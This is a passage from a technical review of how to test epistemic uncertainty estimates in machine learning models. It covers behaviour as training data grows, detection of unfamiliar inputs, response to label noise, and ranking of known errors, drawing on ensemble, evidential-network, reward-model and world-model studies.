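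Varying the amount of training data can reveal evidential networks that pass the train–test check by memorising their labels. Shen and colleagues trained several kinds of these networks on samples of increasing size and measured the mean mutual-information score on a held-out set. Accuracy rose, but the score stayed almost constant, as expected from the networks' fixed training target. They report that their remedy, a single network that imitates several networks trained on random subsets, does not have this problem.

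An estimate can also pass automatically. Young notes that at least one widely used evidential method for regression builds the decline into its formula. A Gaussian process with fixed hyperparameters passes both this test and the train–test check whatever the labels are.

Ordinary ensembles sometimes fail, as they did below about a thousand CIFAR-10 images in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*. In a follow-up, Fellaji and colleagues trained small networks of five widths on between 0.5% and 100% of three image collections. They counted how often a step to the next larger training set lowered the mean mutual-information score:

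| Method | Handwritten digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 100% | 88% | 42% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 100% | 92% | 77% |
| Dropout with label smoothing | 78% | 55% | 38% |
| Evidential network | 92% | 88% | 92% |
| Ensemble with conflictual loss | 100% | 97% | 98% |

The evidential network's 92% on CIFAR-10 can be consistent with the nearly constant scores that Shen and colleagues found, because the percentages count declines of any size. An estimate that declines by a tiny amount at each step would score 100%. Reports of any such test should therefore include the size of the decline.

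Fellaji and colleagues attribute the low scores on small training sets to networks that give similar predictions when they have learned almost nothing. Label smoothing makes this worse, because it pushes every network towards equal probabilities for all classes. Their conflictual loss instead makes each network in the ensemble favour a different class, as if its training data included one invented example of that class for every twenty real ones. The networks then disagree when there is little data, and real labels gradually outweigh these preferences.

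They conclude that failures can only come from a poor approximation to the posterior, since they proved that the exact score falls on average. This is too strong, because real labels can legitimately make an overconfident model less certain, as shown earlier. The length of training may matter too. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, the fully connected networks made 200 passes over their CIFAR-10 images, regardless of the size of the training set. If the batch size was fixed, a network with 500 images received only 1% as many updates as one with 50,000, and its predictions may still have been close to where they started.

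Both studies also expected larger models to be more uncertain, because more settings of their parameters can fit the same data. For Bayesian linear regression with $p$ uncorrelated inputs, prior variance $\tau^2$ and noise variance $s^2$, Fellaji and colleagues give the average posterior variance as

$$\frac{p}{1/\tau^2+n/s^2}.$$

With both variances equal to 1 and 99 examples, the linear formula gives 0.1 for 10 inputs and 0.5 for 50. But in their experiments with ordinary ensembles, the score never rose with model size on handwritten digits, and it rose in only 15% of the steps on CIFAR-10. Kirsch's explanation, that a wide network averages over its own parts, would account for this. Model size is a less reliable test than data size because the linear formula may not apply to neural networks. Comparisons of data sizes should therefore use the same model throughout.

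### When more of the same data cannot help

A sound estimate of epistemic uncertainty need not fall everywhere as the training set grows. Young proves this with an example in which inputs come from two regions, A and B, and all the training data come from A. The labels in A are fair coin flips, while the labels in B are all positive or all negative, depending on a single hidden coin flip. Labels from A carry no information about the hidden flip, so the epistemic uncertainty at B stays at 1 bit however many training examples come from A, though a single label from B would reduce it to zero.

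If 10% of the labels in B are wrong at random, the epistemic uncertainty there starts at 0.531 bits. Data from A still does not change it, but one label from B lowers it to 0.211 bits on average, and two lower it to 0.120. A few training examples from B may not be enough in practice. By Young's bound, if one training example in 12,800 comes from B, at least a quarter of the original uncertainty remains on average after training on 10,000 examples.

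Young concludes that two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. The uncertainty at B is entirely epistemic according to the mutual-information score, but not if "epistemic" means that more training data would remove it. Young therefore distinguishes between uncertainty that more data from the same source can remove and uncertainty that only data from elsewhere can remove.

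Young's example does not justify an estimate that stays flat on a held-out split. Held-out inputs come from the same source as the training data, so in the example they would all be in region A, where the true epistemic uncertainty is zero. The objection applies when the test inputs come from another source. Kendall and Gal also tested their networks on indoor photographs from a different collection. With four times as much training data, the street-scene network's epistemic variance on these photographs rose slightly, from 10.9 to 11.8 thousandths. The depth network's variance fell from 15.0 to 4.87. Neither change alone shows whether the estimate is sound, because it is unclear how much the extra training images should have taught the networks about indoor scenes.

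Young also offers a statistical test of whether more data from the same source can help. If it cannot, the true epistemic uncertainty never falls as the training set grows, so a clear fall rejects the hypothesis that more data cannot help. Young tried the test on pairs of Gaussian processes, for which the uncertainty about which process generated the data can be calculated exactly. Each test compared 8,000 training sets of 2 examples with 8,000 of 24. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the fall must exceed 0.021 nats to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

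In one pair, the processes were identical within the range of the training data and differed only outside it. The average uncertainty at a distant point was unchanged to five decimal places, and none of ten tests rejected the hypothesis. In the other pair, one process had four times the variance of the other everywhere, so training data could distinguish them. The uncertainty fell by 0.036 nats, and all ten tests rejected the hypothesis.

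The test works in one direction only, because a flat curve can also mean that the uncertainty falls too slowly to detect. Two training set sizes may also be too few. With two processes whose functions varied at different speeds, the uncertainty at a moderately distant point rose until there were about 12 examples and then fell. A more serious problem is that the test needs the true epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble's disagreement can shrink merely because its members converge, which would look like evidence that more data had helped.

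### Unfamiliar data should score higher

An estimate of epistemic uncertainty should normally be higher on inputs unlike anything in the training data. In Kendall and Gal's fully trained networks, the epistemic variance was higher on the indoor photographs than on familiar test images, by a factor of 1.8 for the depth network and 8.7 for the street-scene network. Cangalovic and colleagues rotated their 33 test scans by 180 degrees, which made them unfamiliar without changing the amount of label noise. The epistemic estimate rose considerably ($p<0.05$), while the aleatoric one fell slightly.

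*The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* reports two situations in which the order reverses. The experiments used fully connected networks of many sizes, trained on CIFAR-10, and compared CIFAR-10 test images with photographs of house numbers. The house numbers had lower average epistemic uncertainty for large networks with few training images and for small networks with many. In both cases, the AUC for detecting them was below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout both showed this pattern. The low scores of large networks with little data fit the other results on small training sets, but the paper offers no explanation for the small networks. For networks trained on handwritten digits, unfamiliar images of clothing scored higher at every size.

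Even an exact estimate of epistemic uncertainty may detect unfamiliar data poorly. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier's uncertainty is about which of its classes is correct, not about whether the input belongs to any of them. A network trained to separate cars from trucks may confidently classify a dog as a truck if the dog shares the features that distinguish trucks from cars. They also argue that, with unlimited training data, the posterior narrows to a single model and epistemic uncertainty disappears, although unfamiliar inputs still exist.

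Li and colleagues placed an approximate Bayesian linear layer on top of a frozen pretrained network and trained it to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the posterior narrowed and the model got worse at detecting unfamiliar images, approaching the performance of a single model with no epistemic uncertainty.

This argument depends on whether familiar data eventually determine the model's predictions everywhere. They can for a linear layer with a limited number of weights. In Young's two-region example they never do, and the exact epistemic uncertainty in region B stays high. Shen and colleagues similarly want the predictions of an ensemble's members to agree on familiar inputs as the data grow, but still differ on unfamiliar ones. The objection of Li and colleagues is therefore strongest for small heads on a frozen backbone and weaker for models flexible enough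 that their predictions can still differ away from the data.

Another limitation of a frozen backbone is that training more heads would not help when its features for unseen inputs overlap heavily with those for training data. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its internal features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and a detector based on distances between features had an AUC of only 0.537.

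A network can detect unfamiliar inputs well without giving a meaningful estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Shen and colleagues found that evidential networks trained on CIFAR-10 detected unfamiliar images better as the penalty $\lambda$ decreased from 0.1 to 0.0001. A smaller penalty makes the network's output more concentrated on familiar images, regardless of the amount of training data. They therefore regard these networks as detectors of unfamiliar inputs rather than measures of uncertainty.

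Training a network to pass this test can also make it worse at its main task. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain on a set of unrelated images. The network detected most kinds of unfamiliar image better, but its accuracy dropped by more than 10% on altered images that still belonged to the original classes.

### Label noise should mainly raise the aleatoric estimate

Noisier training labels should raise the aleatoric estimate. The expected change in the epistemic estimate depends on the measure. In least squares, the epistemic (posterior) variance at an input with leverage $h$ is $s^2h$, so it doubles when the noise variance $s^2$ doubles. The mutual-information score at the same input is $\tfrac12\ln(1+h)$ nats, which does not depend on the noise.

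Classification is similar when the training set is large. For two classes, a result by Jain and Bates implies that the score is approximately

$$I\approx\frac{\text{variance of the predicted probability}}{2p(1-p)}\ \text{nats},$$

where $p$ is the true probability. In the earlier example with about 20 labels for similar images, the score is therefore about 0.025 nats whether $p$ is 0.5 or 0.95, even though the variance differs. A sound mutual-information score should barely respond to added noise, but a sound variance estimate may rise noticeably.

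Cangalovic and colleagues ran a controlled version of this test with the mutual-information score. To imitate annotators with two different habits, they extended the liver outline by three voxels (about 7.5 mm) in each slice of half their 32 training scans. They again trained three networks and compared them with networks trained on the original outlines. The aleatoric estimate increased substantially ($p<0.0001$) and formed a broader band around the liver. The epistemic estimate increased slightly and became blurred around both the original and the extended outline.

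They consider the epistemic increase reasonable because the networks had in effect learned two versions of the task. But nothing in a new scan shows which labelling habit its annotator would have had, and more scans labelled the same way would not make this predictable. At least part of the increase is therefore probably aleatoric uncertainty that has leaked into the epistemic estimate. Training on more data with the same noise would help separate the two, because only the genuine epistemic uncertainty should shrink.

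The experiment also revealed a poor aleatoric estimate. Some of the networks had an extra output that learned to reduce the penalty for errors on ambiguous voxels, and researchers often interpret this output as aleatoric uncertainty. When Cangalovic and colleagues added label noise, which should increase aleatoric uncertainty, the output's average fell, and it varied visibly between the three trained networks. The aleatoric estimate from the mutual-information decomposition of the same networks' predictions increased as expected.

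The training loss can change which estimate reflects ambiguity. With the Dice loss, which rewards overlap between the predicted and the true liver, the epistemic estimate became high along the boundaries and the aleatoric one shrank to a faint border. The usual cross-entropy loss produced the opposite pattern. The Dice loss tends to make networks overconfident, so a plausible explanation is that each network predicts its own boundary with high confidence, and ambiguous labels then show up as disagreement between networks.

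### Uncertainty should track known error

The most direct test checks whether the model makes larger errors where its epistemic uncertainty is higher. Noise in ordinary labels complicates this comparison, because a model that correctly predicts a 60% chance of an outcome still seems wrong 40% of the time.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, avoided this problem by making the true probabilities known. They first trained a reward model, the oracle, on human comparisons between pairs of summaries to predict the probability that people would prefer one summary to the other. They then drew artificial labels from these probabilities and trained an ensemble on a subset of the data with these labels. For each pair, they measured the ensemble's error as the divergence between its prediction and the oracle's, and its epistemic uncertainty as the variance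 between its members' predictions.

The rank correlation between epistemic uncertainty and error was 0.25 with three ensemble members and at most 0.36 with 42. In a separate experiment with human labels, the ensemble's averaged probabilities were well calibrated, so its total uncertainty was about right on average even though the epistemic part only weakly predicted individual errors. Training on 4,096 human comparisons selected for high ensemble disagreement gave no better accuracy than training on comparisons chosen at random.

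Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained language model. Only the final layer started from different random weights, and a form of bootstrapping made no significant difference. They did not test this explanation with separately pretrained models. They also studied only one task, comparing summaries.

A correlation of 0.36 is not as bad as it may appear, because even with a perfect uncertainty estimate, an uncertain prediction can happen to be almost exactly right. If every error comes from a Gaussian distribution with exactly the stated variance, and the natural logarithm of that variance has a standard deviation of 1 across inputs, the rank correlation between the variance and the squared error is only about 0.45. If the standard deviation is 2, the correlation is about 0.7. A fair assessment compares the measured correlation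 with the correlation for errors simulated from the model's own uncertainties.

Rank correlation is also unaffected by scale, so it could not distinguish the linear ensembles with different starting scales described earlier. A test that groups inputs with similar uncertainty can also check scale. Within each group, the mean squared error against the true probability or value should be close to the mean epistemic variance. If only noisy labels are available, the mean squared error against the labels should be close to the sum of the mean epistemic and aleatoric variances.

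Uncertainty that ranks errors well on familiar inputs may not do so on unfamiliar ones. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested world models, which predict how a situation will change after a series of actions. Five models with different random seeds predicted the movements of a simulated running robot. When the actions came from a controller trained for the task, the rank correlation between the models' disagreement and their error was 0.678 (95% interval 0.635 to 0.719). With random actions, it was 0.027 (−0.029 to 0.080).

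In a follow-up, Vakalis varied the starting situations and the actions separately. The correlation weakened as either moved further from the training data. This is a problem for planning, since a program that searches for good actions may well evaluate unusual ones.

Adding a measure of distance from the training data was not a general solution. An equal mix of disagreement and distance improved the ranking slightly for the original five models, by 0.024. Vakalis then applied the same mix, without adjusting it, to two other kinds of world model:

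| World model | Disagreement alone | Equal mix | Distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.756 | 0.521 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.388 | 0.140 |

The mix was reliably worse than disagreement alone for both. These results cover one simulated robot and one way of combining the scores, so another correction might work better. They also show how much the correlation can vary between models on the same task, which makes it hard to justify a single pass mark for all models.

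### What ensembles leave out

A weak relation between disagreement and error can also arise because disagreement covers only some sources of epistemic uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues list five:

| Source | Meaning | Does an ordinary ensemble capture it? |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | Even the best model of the chosen kind is wrong | No |
| Estimation bias | Limited data or regularisation pulls predictions away from the best model in a consistent direction | No |
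| Data uncertainty | A different training sample would have produced a different model | No, because all members share one training set |
| Procedural uncertainty | A different random seed would have produced a different model | Yes |
| Distributional uncertainty | New data follow different rules from the training data | Not directly |

Jain and Bates reach a more favourable conclusion about ordinary ensembles, because random seeds accounted for most of the disagreement they measured. The two positions are compatible because Jain and Bates's total includes only data and procedural uncertainty. Ordinary ensembles may capture most of the variation between models and still miss errors that all the models share.

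Shared errors tend to be counted as aleatoric uncertainty, and a comparison with ordinary labels can miss them. Suppose the mean squared difference between predictions and labels is 0.05 for some group of inputs, and the model's estimated aleatoric variance is also 0.05, with almost no epistemic variance. The total matches the observed error. But if repeated measurements of the same inputs have a variance of only 0.01, the remaining 0.04 is error that better knowledge could remove. Finding it requires repeated labels or an oracle like the one Gleave and Irving used.

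| Test | What a pass makes unlikely | Faults that can remain | Why a sound estimate might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training data | A score that ignores the amount of data | Wrong scale; a decline built into the formula; members that all converge | Test inputs from a region the training data never cover; surprising labels |
| Unfamiliar data | A score that stays flat or falls on the unfamiliar sources tested | A good detector with no meaningful uncertainty; failure on other sources | The training data may determine the model's predictions even on unfamiliar inputs |
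| Added label noise | An epistemic score that mainly reflects label noise | Wrong scale; shared errors | The epistemic variance can rise with the noise even when the mutual-information score does not |
| Rank correlation with known error | A useless ordering of the inputs tested | Wrong scale; poor ranking on less familiar inputs | Luck in individual errors; little variation in the true uncertainty |
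| Mean squared error in groups of similar uncertainty | A badly wrong scale on the inputs tested | Shared errors counted as noise, if only ordinary labels are available | Too few examples per group |
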